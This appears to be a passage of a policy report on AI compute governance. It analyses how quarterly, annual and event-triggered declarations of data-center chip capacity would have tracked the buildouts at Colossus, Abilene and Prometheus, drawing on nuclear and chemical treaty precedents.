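| 15 months (oldest annual figure, due 31 March) | 77% | 70% | 65% |
| 16.5 months (oldest annual figure, due 15 May) | 80% | 73% | 68% |

The capacity figure in an annual declaration is already three months old on the day the owner files it. For a site growing at the record rate, that delay alone means the figure leaves out about a quarter of the site's capacity.

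The last column is lower only because megawatts leave out the growth that comes from more efficient chips.

The growth rate is uncertain. When Epoch AI randomly varied its data 1,000 times, 90 percent of the resulting trends showed growth of between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year. At those rates, a twelve-month-old figure would miss between 57 and 80 percent of current capacity, and a three-month-old figure would miss between 19 and 33 percent.

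Individual sites also don't grow steadily. On 15 June 2026, the latest quarterly declaration for Colossus 2 would have described the site as it was 76 days earlier. It would have missed 75 percent of the site's capacity, compared with the 22 percent the formula gives for that age, because two large clusters had opened in the meantime. Capacity at Colossus 1 has not changed since November 2025, so any declaration describing the site since then would still be correct.

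The record for largest data center could also go unbroken for a while. In June, Epoch AI expected no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, but Colossus 2 itself has grown by a third since then.

### The world total

The steps average out across many sites, so the formula should work better for their combined capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's AI computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in the year to autumn 2026, which gives the doubling time of 8.7 months. The nine months in an Epoch AI headline refer to the capacity of the new chips sold each quarter, rather than total capacity. Growth used to be faster. An older Epoch AI estimate put the growth in total capacity since 2022 at 3.3 times a year, the same rate as the largest single site.

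The total is harder to establish because the published figures seem to contradict each other. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put it at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. (The month is from The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).) Four months later, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gave figures of about 20 million, 16 million and 12 million for the end of 2025.

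The 20 million are chips that manufacturers had sold by then. The other two figures are estimates of how many were running, assuming installation takes one quarter or two. By the same estimates, manufacturers had sold about 16 million by the end of September 2025, so the January figure probably left out most of the fourth quarter. The one-quarter delay seems more plausible, because CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, told investors in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it spoke of weeks. About 16 million is therefore the best starting point for a declaration of operating capacity, though it is rough because most of the estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

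Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported that more than 60 large sites, some of them unfinished, had about 12 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, or 27 percent of the world's deployed capacity. That implies a world total of about 44 million, which is too high if capacity grew 2.6 times a year from 20 million at the end of 2025. At that rate, only about 33 million chips would have been sold by mid-2026, with fewer running. Liang may have combined an old percentage with a new capacity figure, since 27 percent is close to the 26 percent that Epoch AI calculated for March, when the sites it tracked had 5.2 million H100-equivalents.

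By September, the tracked sites accounted for 44 percent of the world total, according to Epoch AI. Globaia, which republishes the database, lists their capacity at the start of that month as 13.9 million H100-equivalents. These figures imply a world total of about 32 million H100-equivalents, which agrees well with the growth rate.

The same copy allows a rough test of the formula. The tracked sites had 6.9 million H100-equivalents on 1 January 2026 and 13.2 million on 1 July, so a declaration covering all their capacity on 1 January would have missed 47 percent of the July capacity. The formula gives 45 percent for a seven-month doubling time and 38 percent for 8.7 months. Globaia fills in the months between observations by assuming gradual growth, and Epoch AI has since lowered some of the estimates, so the agreement is only approximate.

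If every owner in the world had declared the chips it was operating on 31 December 2025, the total would have been about 16 million H100-equivalents. If growth continues at 2.6 times a year, about 53 million will be running just before the next annual declaration arrives at the end of March 2027. The undeclared 37 million would be about 25 times the present capacity of Colossus 2. Under quarterly reporting, the undeclared share would never exceed about a third.

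### Training on undeclared chips

An international agreement might limit how many operations a developer can use to train a model. Calculating how long undeclared capacity would take to complete a training run of a given size shows whether that capacity could matter for such a limit.

An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Epoch AI. At 16-bit precision, it can perform about half as many, or 990 trillion. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so this estimate assumes that they reach 40 percent of their peak speed. At 16-bit precision, 100,000 H100s would then perform about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, reaching 10²⁴ operations in about 7 hours and 10²⁶ in about 29 days. Training at 8-bit precision with the same utilization would take half as long.

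The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. The table compares the largest gaps under quarterly reporting with the time needed for a run of 10²⁶ operations and for one the size of Grok 4's.

| Site | Undeclared H100-equivalents | Longest period at that level | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
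| Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 102 days | 29 days | 146 days |
| Colossus 2 | 834,000 | 75 days | 3.5 days | 18 days |
| Abilene | 510,000 | 28 days | 5.7 days | 29 days |
| Prometheus | 419,000 | 42 days | 7 days | 35 days |

At all four sites, the owner could have completed a run of 10²⁶ operations on chips that no quarterly declaration had yet listed. At Colossus 2 and Prometheus, there was also enough time for a run as large as Grok 4's. There was enough time at Abilene too, but the run would have been a day short of finishing if half of the site's undeclared chips had not been running since September.

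From October 2025 to 5 December 2026, the chips at Colossus 2 left undeclared under annual reporting could have performed about 7.6 × 10²⁷ operations, enough for 15 training runs the size of Grok 4's. Those left undeclared under quarterly reporting could have performed about 4.5 × 10²⁷, enough for nine.

Epoch AI finds that the largest training runs grow about fivefold a year. This growth slightly favors quarterly reporting, because larger runs take longer to finish on undeclared chips. A run five times the size of Grok 4's would need 88 days on the 834,000 undeclared H100-equivalents at Colossus 2, longer than the 75-day gap under quarterly reporting.

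These figures are upper limits, because owners also use their chips to serve customers, and Epoch AI notes that the largest data center is not necessarily the largest training cluster, even if its computers share a network. Still, the quarterly gap at Colossus 2 was more than twice the total computing capacity available to OpenAI at the end of 2024, which was about 386,000 H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*.

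### How the four buildouts compare

The sites differ most in the time before they opened.

| Site | Start of construction to first operation | First operation to latest increase | Largest single increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Colossus 1 | 109 days | 345 days | 100,000 |
| Colossus 2 | 233 days | 374 days | 556,000 |
| Abilene | 483 days | 401 days | 255,000 |
| Prometheus | 1,279 days | 321 days | 332,000 |

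Meta took almost twelve times as long to open its first AI building at Prometheus as xAI took to start running its first chips at Colossus 1. After opening, all four data centers grew at least fivefold in about a year, in a few large steps, most of them two to six months apart. A quarterly declaration takes about that long to reflect new capacity, so a single step could leave such a large gap even under the quarterly schedule.

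Like these four, other sites added capacity soon after a reporting period ended. In June 2026, Epoch AI dated the opening of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, with 450,000 H100-equivalents, to 16 April, about two weeks after the end of a quarter. A quarterly declaration would have shown it on 29 August and an annual one in March 2027. At DayOne's Nusajaya site in Malaysia, capacity rose from 34,000 to 280,000 H100-equivalents by 22 January 2026, three weeks after the annual reference date. The April and January dates could both be off by months.

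If owners also had to declare sites under construction, an annual declaration would have listed Prometheus years before its first AI building opened and Abilene about six months before opening. It would have listed the two sites in converted buildings only after they began operating, Colossus 2 more than five months after and Colossus 1 more than seven.

On a quarterly schedule, the owner would have had to declare Colossus 2 as a construction site by 30 May 2025, 142 days before it opened. The deadline for Colossus 1 would have been 29 August 2024, when 25,000 of its chips had already been running for 18 days. The other 75,000 came online four days after that deadline.

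## Quarterly reports and the 90-day register

At least two published texts would require reports on AI clusters about four times a year: a draft treaty from a research institute and a rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 but never finalized.

### A draft treaty with a 90-day register

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of very capable AI, proposed the treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity until developers know how to build such systems safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². To enforce these limits, the coalition would bring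 nearly all AI chips into declared facilities.

Each state would submit a register of its chip clusters within 120 days after the treaty takes effect, and an updated one at least every 90 days. The register would list the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. It would cover every cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

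The threshold is so low because the limits on training are low. At half their peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. An owner of undeclared chips could therefore reach the monitored range but would struggle to reach the banned one. Scher and colleagues did not set the threshold much lower because few hobbyists own 16 H100s and because small clusters are hard to find. They expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to locate and those below 100 to be quite difficult.

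The notes explain the threshold at length but do not explain the choice of 90 days. An earlier version, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has the same two deadlines and describes many of its numbers as guesses.

A 90-day register could not enforce the training ban by itself. The 834,000 H100-equivalents that quarterly reporting would have missed at Colossus 2 could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 50 minutes. The draft relies for enforcement on inspectors with ongoing access to the chips and on 14 days' notice before anyone moves chips. The inspectors can check their chip counts against the register.

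The draft also requires every covered cluster to be in a declared facility, so a state would apparently have to declare a new site before its chips arrived. Only growth at known sites could wait for the next update, but that growth can be large. In spring 2026, Colossus 2 quadrupled in less time than passes between updates.

Scher and colleagues also sketch how governments might reach such a treaty in stages. In an early stage, the United States and China would exchange confidential disclosures once a year, including the locations and capacities of data centers. That stage would have all the gaps of annual reporting, with no inspections yet to compensate for them.

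### The US proposal of 2024

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its proposal in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal, on 11 September 2024. It covered using more than 10²⁶ operations to train an AI model, and acquiring or developing a cluster that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second and had a network faster than 300 gigabits per second.

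The proposal did not specify the numerical precision for counting operations per second. Reaching the cluster threshold takes about 51,000 H100s at 8-bit precision and about 101,000 at 16-bit. Nine days before BIS published the rule, Musk had announced that Colossus 1, the largest AI data center in the world, was running 100,000 H100s. That would have put it at nearly twice the threshold at 8-bit precision but just below it at 16-bit. The rule's phrase "theoretical maximum" favors the 8-bit count. Even so, *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) notes that a threshold of 10²⁰ would miss some clusters capable of training frontier models.

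Companies would have had 15 days after the end of each quarter to notify BIS by email, and the notice would have had to include anything they planned for the following six months. BIS would then have sent detailed questions, which companies would have had 30 days to answer. After reporting an activity, a company would have had to keep filing for seven more quarters, even if only to confirm that it had nothing to report.

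This schedule suits fast projects far better than a report on existing capacity because it looks six months ahead. Notices come about every three months, so a company that plans a cluster more than about 92 days ahead must always list it in advance. xAI took about 122 days to build Colossus 1. Under this rule, its notice of 15 July 2024 would have included the full cluster, 49 days before Musk announced it was online. A quarterly report of operating capacity would have shown all 100,000 chips in October at the earliest.

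BIS based the proposal on Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. The Trump administration rescinded that order in January 2025 as part of an effort to remove what it considered regulatory obstacles, according to Paul Hastings' *White House Releases AI Action Plan*. The rule never took effect, and AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists it as proposed but not enacted. BIS had collected one round of answers through a mandatory survey in January 2024, but no quarterly notice came due.

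### Most other proposals leave the interval open

Researchers often propose registers of AI chips but rarely say how often to update them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware. Seven include a registry of chip locations, and five include reports on how owners use their computing capacity. The comparison covers size thresholds for monitoring or licensing hardware, which range from 16 H100s in the draft treaty to about 1,000 in another proposal, but it does not cover reporting intervals.

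*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a global registry in which chip makers report production and sales, and inspectors compare the entries with factory logs and customs documents. It doesn't specify how often chip makers must report. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), data-center operators keep a running record of the work their chips do, so the relevant interval is how often inspectors read that record.

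Existing US export rules are more specific. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, write that data centers approved in advance to receive controlled chips must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Chip factories report every quarter on certain customers. Avellar and Grunewald propose twice-yearly reports on the use of computing capacity. At the largest sites, this would leave longer gaps between reports than either the draft treaty or the 2024 rule.

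### What quarterly reports would achieve

Quarterly reports would have cut the average undeclared capacity at the four sites by 39 to 59 percent. They would also make an unlisted cluster stronger evidence of cheating, because its owner could lawfully leave it off the register for less time, at most 90 days if the register is accurate on the day of filing.

Quarterly returns would also reveal honest mistakes sooner, because each one gives inspectors a new figure to compare with chip sales and with the previous return. But if the returns are deliberately false, four a year are no better than one. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Supermicro, who allegedly showed inspectors fake servers with copied serial numbers after shipping the real ones to China.

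BIS also argued that a regular calendar helps companies plan and eases their burden. Large owners already need most of the information themselves, since they regularly replace failed chips. One study of 1,056 Nvidia chips, cited by Avellar and Grunewald, found a failure rate of about 0.45 percent a year. If the chips at Colossus 2 failed at that rate, SpaceX would have to change about 650 serial numbers in each quarterly register, which is routine for a company that tracks its own repairs.

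### Cost, secrecy and too many returns

Reporting would cost the largest companies little. BIS estimated that complying with its rule would take all companies together 5,000 hours a year and that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. Split among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two weeks of one person's work per quarter. This includes time for answering questions about model safety and cybersecurity, which a chip register would not include. At an assumed $200 an hour, each company would spend about $67,000 a year, which is negligible beside the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic pays SpaceX.

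The same effort would be a serious burden for a university with 17 H100s, since $67,000 is about an eighth of the cluster's cost. But a bare list of chips would take far less work. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on chips with built-in means of enforcing rules, argues that a registry can have a comparatively low threshold because it costs little to manage. A registry would also make it easier to extend oversight to smaller clusters later if they proved more dangerous than expected.

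Commercial secrecy is a harder problem. A regulator that collected reports on computing use would learn a great deal about the most advanced AI projects, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that even a single employee who left for a competitor or another country could cause substantial harm. Governments would also worry that the register could serve as a list of military targets, because the draft treaty concentrates chips partly so that other states can disable them if a government breaks the rules.

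Confidential filing would reduce these risks. BIS promised to treat the answers as confidential under the Defense Production Act, and Scher and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons under a classified agreement in 1991. An annual declaration would reveal the same locations, so quarterly reports would mainly add information about timing. Oracle and SpaceX already publish some of that timing information for investors. Plans for the next six months are more sensitive, because a leak could reveal a site to competitors before the company has bought the land.

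Inspectors could also receive more returns than they can check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that physical inspections are labor-intensive and hard to scale. The number of returns depends heavily on the threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite 2023 estimates that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, which is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100. These figures include data centers without AI chips but probably miss some sites, especially in China.

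If every site filed quarterly, the higher threshold would produce between 1,300 and 5,300 reports a year and the lower one between 40,000 and 120,000. The IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, so an agency of similar size might be able to monitor the larger data centers, but it could not visit tens of thousands of small ones. The draft treaty would reduce the number of sites by moving small clusters into shared facilities.

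Inspectors would not need to examine every return closely, either. A site that has stopped growing, such as Colossus 1, could file a short "no change" notice each quarter. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that language models could do much of the document review for BIS, which has a small budget and outdated technology. An agreement could also require quarterly reports only from sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents and annual reports from the rest. A small site that grew past the threshold would have to start reporting quarterly at once, because otherwise it could hide its growth for a year.

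### How much a filing delay takes away

A long filing delay can undo much of the benefit of frequent reports. Going from half-yearly to quarterly reports makes the oldest figure on file about three months fresher. Cutting the filing delay from 90 days to 15 makes it 75 days fresher without adding any reports.

The gap that opened at Colossus 2 in June 2026 would have lasted 75 days with a 60-day filing delay, 30 days with the 15-day delay in the US proposal, and 15 days with a register that was accurate on the day of filing, if the update fell on 30 June. A training run the size of Grok 4's would have taken 18 days on the undeclared chips, so only the 15-day gap would have been too short for it.

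A company that reports its own chips directly has fewer steps to complete than a government that must first collect figures from its chemical industry. Fifteen days may therefore be realistic, even though some states miss the chemical treaty's 90-day deadline. The draft treaty asks for an "updated and accurate" register every 90 days but does not say how old the count may be when the state files it.

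### Would an annual forecast do instead?

An owner could also file once a year and add a forecast for the coming year, as states do under the chemical treaty. The forecast's usefulness would depend on how well companies can predict their own construction. The table compares some published plans with what happened.

| Plan | Prediction | Outcome so far | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, January 2026 | 1.5 GW at Colossus 2 in April | 490 MW of IT power on 6 April | Two to three times too high |
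| Musk, September 2026 | 770,000 chips at Colossus 2 in early October | About 580,000 on 28 October | A third too high |
| State filing, Abilene Building 6 | Fit-out finished on 26 May 2026 | Building delivered by 10 September | Up to 107 days late |
| State filing, Temple | Completion on 1 March 2026 | Reported activity from 9 December 2025 | 82 days early |
| Oracle, September 2025 | First Shackelford building in the second half of 2026 | Filing now gives February 2027 | One to eight months late |
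| OpenAI and Oracle, September 2025 | 600 MW expansion at Abilene for OpenAI | 900 MW campus under construction for Microsoft | A third too low, wrong user |
| Crusoe, spring 2026 | All eight Abilene buildings finished by the end of 2026 | Probably finished by 1 November | None, if the estimate is right |

(The range in the first row allows for the possibility that Musk's figure included cooling.)

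These plans are a small and uneven sample. Musk was addressing the public and might have been more careful under a legal duty to forecast. The two state filings were off by roughly three months, the length of a quarterly reporting interval, one in each direction.

Even a poor forecast can be more accurate than an old count. A declaration for 31 December 2025 would have put Colossus 2 at 239 megawatts of IT power. By 6 April the site had twice that, and the old count was still at least as close as Musk's forecast of 1.5 gigawatts. By 28 October the site had 1,246 megawatts, more than five times the old count, while Musk's forecast was about 20 percent too high.

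A company cannot forecast construction it has not yet planned. On the chemical treaty's calendar, forecasts for 2024 were due at the start of November 2023, almost six months before work began at Colossus 1. xAI had probably not chosen Memphis by then. It bought the warehouse for Colossus 2 in March 2025, four months after the deadline for that year's forecasts.

If exceeding the forecast counted as a violation, owners would also have a reason to declare more than they expected to build. A forecast of 1.5 gigawatts of IT power would have covered every expansion at Colossus 2 through October 2026, so an inspector who found five times the capacity recorded in the last count would have had no grounds for complaint.

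The US proposal dealt with some of these problems by limiting forecasts to six months ahead and requiring a new notice every quarter, so a wrong prediction would have stood for about three months, whereas in an annual return it could stand for a year. An annual AI forecast would need something like the chemical treaty's short-notice rule for additions, and at sites like the two in Memphis, most of the useful information would probably come from those additions.

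## Reports triggered by construction, chip deliveries and power

The chemical treaty's short-notice rule is an event trigger, meaning that it requires a report when something happens rather than on a fixed date. An AI agreement could attach triggers to any stage of a build, from the decision to go ahead to the delivery of the latest batch of chips. Early triggers give more warning, but the owner knows less at that stage about what the site will contain.

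### Warning times at the four sites

The table shows how many days before first operation each event happened, which is how much warning an owner would have given by reporting it the same day. Epoch AI dates first operation to 11 August 2024 at Colossus 1, 19 October 2025 at Colossus 2, 26 September 2025 at Abilene and 14 October 2025 at Prometheus.

| Event | Colossus 1 | Colossus 2 | Abilene | Prometheus |
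|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision or site purchase | At least 109 | 226 (purchase) | More than 483 | More than 1,279 |
| Start of construction | 109 | 233 | 483 | 1,279 |
| Application for power or turbines | At least 13 | Turbines needed no permit at first | Substation already there in 2022 | About 17 months, for the first tents only |
| First chips delivered | 19–38 | At least 80 | 88–117 | Unknown |
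| First operation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each further step in capacity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A trigger tied to buying land would have been useful only at Colossus 2. xAI leased the factory for Colossus 1, and Meta has been on its New Albany campus since 2017, according to Data Center Frontier's *Meta’s Dual-Track Data Center Strategy*. A trigger tied to the decision to build would also cover leases and existing campuses, but only the company knows when it decided.

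A notice at the start of construction would have given more than three months' warning at every site. At Prometheus, though, it might have described an ordinary data center, because Meta cleared the land in April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The tents there are a better test, and a notice for each of the first four would have given roughly 12 to 17 months' warning, based on the city permits in Baxtel's *Meta*.

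Power applications are less dependable triggers. At Colossus 1, the request for grid power was public 13 days before first operation, but the gas-turbine permit that Epoch AI lists dates from July 2025, eleven months after operation began. At Colossus 2 and Abilene, a trigger tied to such applications might have missed the first chips. An agreement could avoid these gaps by defining its own trigger, such as any contract for more than a set number of megawatts, including contracts for rented turbines.

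Chip orders come earlier than deliveries but are harder to tie to a site. Some of the chips at Colossus 1 had originally gone to Tesla, so a report on the order would have named the wrong company. Orders also change. In 2025, Data Center Dynamics relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI and Oracle would install 64,000 GB200 chips at Abilene by the end of 2026. Oracle's figures suggest it had delivered about 296,000 by August 2026, more than four times as many.

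Reports triggered by chip deliveries give less warning than those triggered by construction, but more accurate numbers. They would also reveal clusters installed in existing buildings, which construction reports could miss. Epoch AI's *Changelog* mentions Meta data centers retrofitted with 129,000 H100s, more than Colossus 1 had in September 2024.

Reports on first operation and later expansions give no advance warning, but they keep the register current. If SpaceX had reported each increase in capacity at Colossus 2 within 14 days, the average undeclared capacity up to 5 December 2026 would have been about 50,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 322,000 under quarterly reporting and 541,000 under annual reporting. A training run the size of Grok 4's would have taken 26 days on the largest increase, 556,000 H100-equivalents, so the report would have arrived before the run could finish. A run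 of 10²⁶ operations would have taken about five days on the same chips and could have finished before the report was due.

### Code 3.1 and Iran's Fordow plant

Nuclear inspectors have tried both a late reporting trigger and an early one. Code 3.1 of the IAEA's agreements with individual states sets the date by which a state must report a new nuclear facility. The 1976 version required the report "normally no later than 180 days before" the facility was due to receive nuclear material, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2009). This left the agency too little time to plan its inspections, so in the early 1990s it made the trigger earlier. Under the modified Code 3.1, a state must send preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build or authorizes construction, whichever comes first, and more detail as the design develops.

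Iran accepted the modified version in February 2003, shortly after the discovery of its secret enrichment plant at Natanz. In March 2007 it told the agency that it was going back to the 180-day rule. In a letter of 21 September 2009, it disclosed a second enrichment plant, at Fordow near Qom.

Inspectors who visited that October found a plant designed for about 3,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) records that the plant was at an advanced stage of construction but had no centrifuges yet. Iran said it planned to start operating in 2011. The older rule would not have required a report until July 2010 for a plant due to receive its first nuclear material on 1 January 2011, so Iran's letter was more than nine months early. Under the modified rule, the letter was between 20 and 27 months late, based on Iran's own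 account of when construction began.

The main legal question was therefore which rule applied. The IAEA held that a state cannot change these arrangements without the agency's agreement, and that the modified rule therefore still bound Iran. The IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009), written six months before the disclosure, supports that view. But the adviser also noted that the agency had accepted the older rule for about two decades, and found it difficult to call a return to it, in itself, a breach of Iran's underlying safeguards agreement. Iran could therefore be violating the reporting arrangement without violating the main treaty obligation.

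The start date was also disputed. According to Global Issues' *New Doubt Cast on U.S. Claim Qom Plant is Illicit* (2009), Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, said construction began in 2008. Iran later told the IAEA that it began in the second half of 2007. Both dates are after Iran withdrew from the modified rule. But satellite images showed construction between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006, and several governments told the IAEA that design work had begun in 2006, when Iran still accepted the rule.

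Iran said the site began as one of several emergency shelters for various organizations, and that its atomic energy organization received it only in 2007. If so, the earlier digging was not yet work on a nuclear plant. Data centers raise the same problem, because a company can build a warehouse and decide later to fill it with AI chips. An agreement should therefore treat the decision to convert a building as a separate trigger for a report.

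The dispute continued after the disclosure. In 2010, the UN Security Council ordered Iran to apply the modified rule (United Nations, 2011). Iran says it stopped applying the rule in February 2021, according to its state news agency (IRNA, 2024). Three years later, the IAEA reported that Iran had broken ground on a reactor near Darkhovin without the required notice, according to FDD's *Iran Failed to Declare New Nuclear Facility, IAEA Reports* (2024), a brief from a Washington institute that campaigns against Iran's nuclear program.

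Iran disclosed Fordow late, and the IAEA wrote that the disclosure reduced its confidence that no other nuclear facilities were under construction. The agency could draw that conclusion only because the modified rule required notice at the start of a project, whereas under the 180-day rule a half-built, unreported plant would have been normal.

### Advance notice of chemicals and missiles

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets its strictest notice periods for Schedule 1, its list of the most dangerous chemicals, which includes nerve agents. Under Part VI of the treaty's verification annex, a state must declare a new Schedule 1 facility at least 180 days before operations begin and give the same notice of planned changes to an already declared facility. It must also conclude an inspection agreement before the new facility starts work, according to the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on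 Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020).

For the less dangerous Schedule 2 chemicals, states must declare any activity added after the annual forecast at least five days before it begins, according to Part VII, paragraph 4(c), of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. The same rule for AI data centers would leave little time to arrange an inspection, but it would put a new cluster in the register before its first chip started computing.

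Transfers also trigger reports. Under the treaty text published by FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, both the sending and the receiving state must report a transfer of Schedule 1 chemicals at least 30 days in advance. Because both states report, a missing report is easy to notice. The treaty relaxes the deadline for medical transfers of up to five milligrams of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison used in diagnostic tests. An AI agreement could make a similar exception for replacement chips.

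The chemical treaty also has a rule for work already under way. When its members added new chemicals to Schedule 1 in 2020, some declared facilities were already working with those chemicals. A strict reading of the 180-day rule would have forced them to stop, but the OPCW let them continue if their governments submitted the paperwork by 2 October, almost four months after the change took effect. Any AI agreement will need a similar provision, because companies will have sites under construction on the day it begins.

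New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, required the two countries to exchange a full database every six months and report most changes to it within five days. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. It remains the closest precedent for a register that stays current between full updates, but the notifications depended on both governments' willingness to keep sending them.

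### A 180-day rule and a 122-day build

The older version of Code 3.1 required notice too late for nuclear plants, because they take years to build. For a project as fast as Colossus 1, the same rule would be very demanding. If the first racks arrived around 4 July 2024, notice would have been due 180 days earlier, on 6 January, more than three months before the road appeared on the site. A rule based on the decision to build would have required notice by then only if xAI had already decided to build.

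If the 180 days were counted back from the start of operations, as in the chemical treaty, the owners would have had to give notice on these dates.

| Capacity | Start of operation | Notice due | Stage of the project on that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, first chips | 11 August 2024 | 13 February 2024 | 71 days before construction |
| Colossus 2, first cluster | 19 October 2025 | 22 April 2025 | 53 days after land clearing began |
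| Colossus 2, second cluster | 6 April 2026 | 8 October 2025 | 11 days before the first cluster opened |
| Colossus 2, third step | 15 June 2026 | 17 December 2025 | Only the first cluster in operation |
| Abilene, Building 1 | 26 September 2025 | 30 March 2025 | 303 days after land clearing began |
| Prometheus, Building 1 | 14 October 2025 | 17 April 2025 | Three years after land clearing began |

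The rule would not have delayed Abilene or Prometheus, since both owners had begun construction long before the notice was due. At Colossus 1, xAI's 122-day construction time implies a start on 3 May. If xAI had given notice that day, it could not have switched on any chips until 30 October, 58 days after Musk announced that all 100,000 were online. To avoid the delay, xAI would have had to give notice about two months before starting work.

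A company that left 100,000 H100s idle for 58 days would lose about 2 × 10²⁶ training operations. Companies would therefore file early, perhaps before they had chosen a building, and might file for several sites they never used. Inspectors would get their 180 days' notice, but some notices would do little more than reserve the option to build.

A shorter period would cause less disruption. A 90-day notice for Colossus 1 would have been due on 13 May 2024, 19 days after construction began. Even 90 days may be too long for expansions, since SpaceX says it brought its second cluster at Colossus 2 online in 64 days. But that expansion was probably part of a longer plan, which the company could have reported before the 64 days began. An agreement could combine the two versions of Code 3.1 by requiring notice as soon as the owner decides to build, and no later than 90 days before operation.

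### Triggers proposed for AI

A bill in the US Senate already proposes a 180-day period for data centers, though for environmental and economic reasons. Senator Mark Warner introduced S.5054, the Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act, in July 2026. Owners of new data centers with a power demand of at least 25 megawatts would have to send two federal agencies estimates of their electricity use, water use and backup power at least 180 days before operating. The law firm King & Spalding describes the terms in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026).

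The disclosures would not include a chip count, but it could be roughly estimated from the electricity figure. The bill would also void confidentiality agreements that block the required disclosures. Utility officials in Memphis had signed such agreements, and voiding them could have made the size of Colossus 1 public months earlier.

Growth at existing sites would be harder to track. After a first disclosure, owners would file annual reports, so each new cluster at Colossus 2 could have gone undisclosed until the next report unless it counted as a new facility.

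The penalties may also be too small to deter the largest owners. A company that knowingly failed to report would pay up to $100,000 a day. If xAI had filed its notice for Colossus 1 on the day construction began and then opened 71 days too soon, the maximum fine for those days would have been $7.1 million, about 0.13 percent of the $5.3 billion that Epoch AI estimates the 100,000-chip cluster cost.

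King & Spalding judged in late July that Congress was unlikely to pass the bill in its current form before the session ends, though the issues could return in 2027.

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a planned transfer of AI chips triggers a report. A state must announce any such transfer, domestic or international, at least 14 days ahead, and the treaty's technical body must approve it before the chips move. Inspectors may watch the transfer. For international transfers, both states coordinate the route, custody and receipt with the technical body. In an emergency, the owner may move the chips first and report as soon as practicable.

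At Colossus 1, a notice due 14 days before the first rack arrived would have come around 20 June 2024, about a month before the first training and 52 days before Epoch AI's date for first operation. Because approval is compulsory, the treaty's technical body could also have stopped the delivery. The draft also requires tracking new chips from the factory until workers install them in a declared cluster. Inspectors could then compare production with arrivals to look for a missing notice.

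The draft also requires states to report any training run above 10²² operations before it starts, and US and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. Article 52 of the EU's AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model meets the threshold for systemic risk, or once the company knows that it will. The law presumes that a model meets this threshold if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Neither rule would reveal a data center that its owner had built but not yet used for a large training run.

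### Deciding when an event has happened

A trigger works only if the owner and the inspectors agree on what counts as the event. For its own timelines, Epoch AI defines the start of construction as the first visible land clearing or building work, and first operation as the first indication of live electrical load or operation. These definitions suit an outside observer with satellite images and permits, but an owner could argue for later dates.

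At Abilene, land clearing began on 31 May 2024, but the first buildings did not start going up until September, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. An owner who treated September as the start of construction would have given about 12 or 13 months' warning instead of 16. First operation there could mean OpenAI's first use of the chips in July 2025 or the completion of the first building that September.

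Outsiders often cannot tell when a data-center building began operating. In spring 2026, Epoch AI moved its estimated opening of Abilene's last two buildings from July to November. Satellite images alone might not show that an owner had reported first operation two months late.

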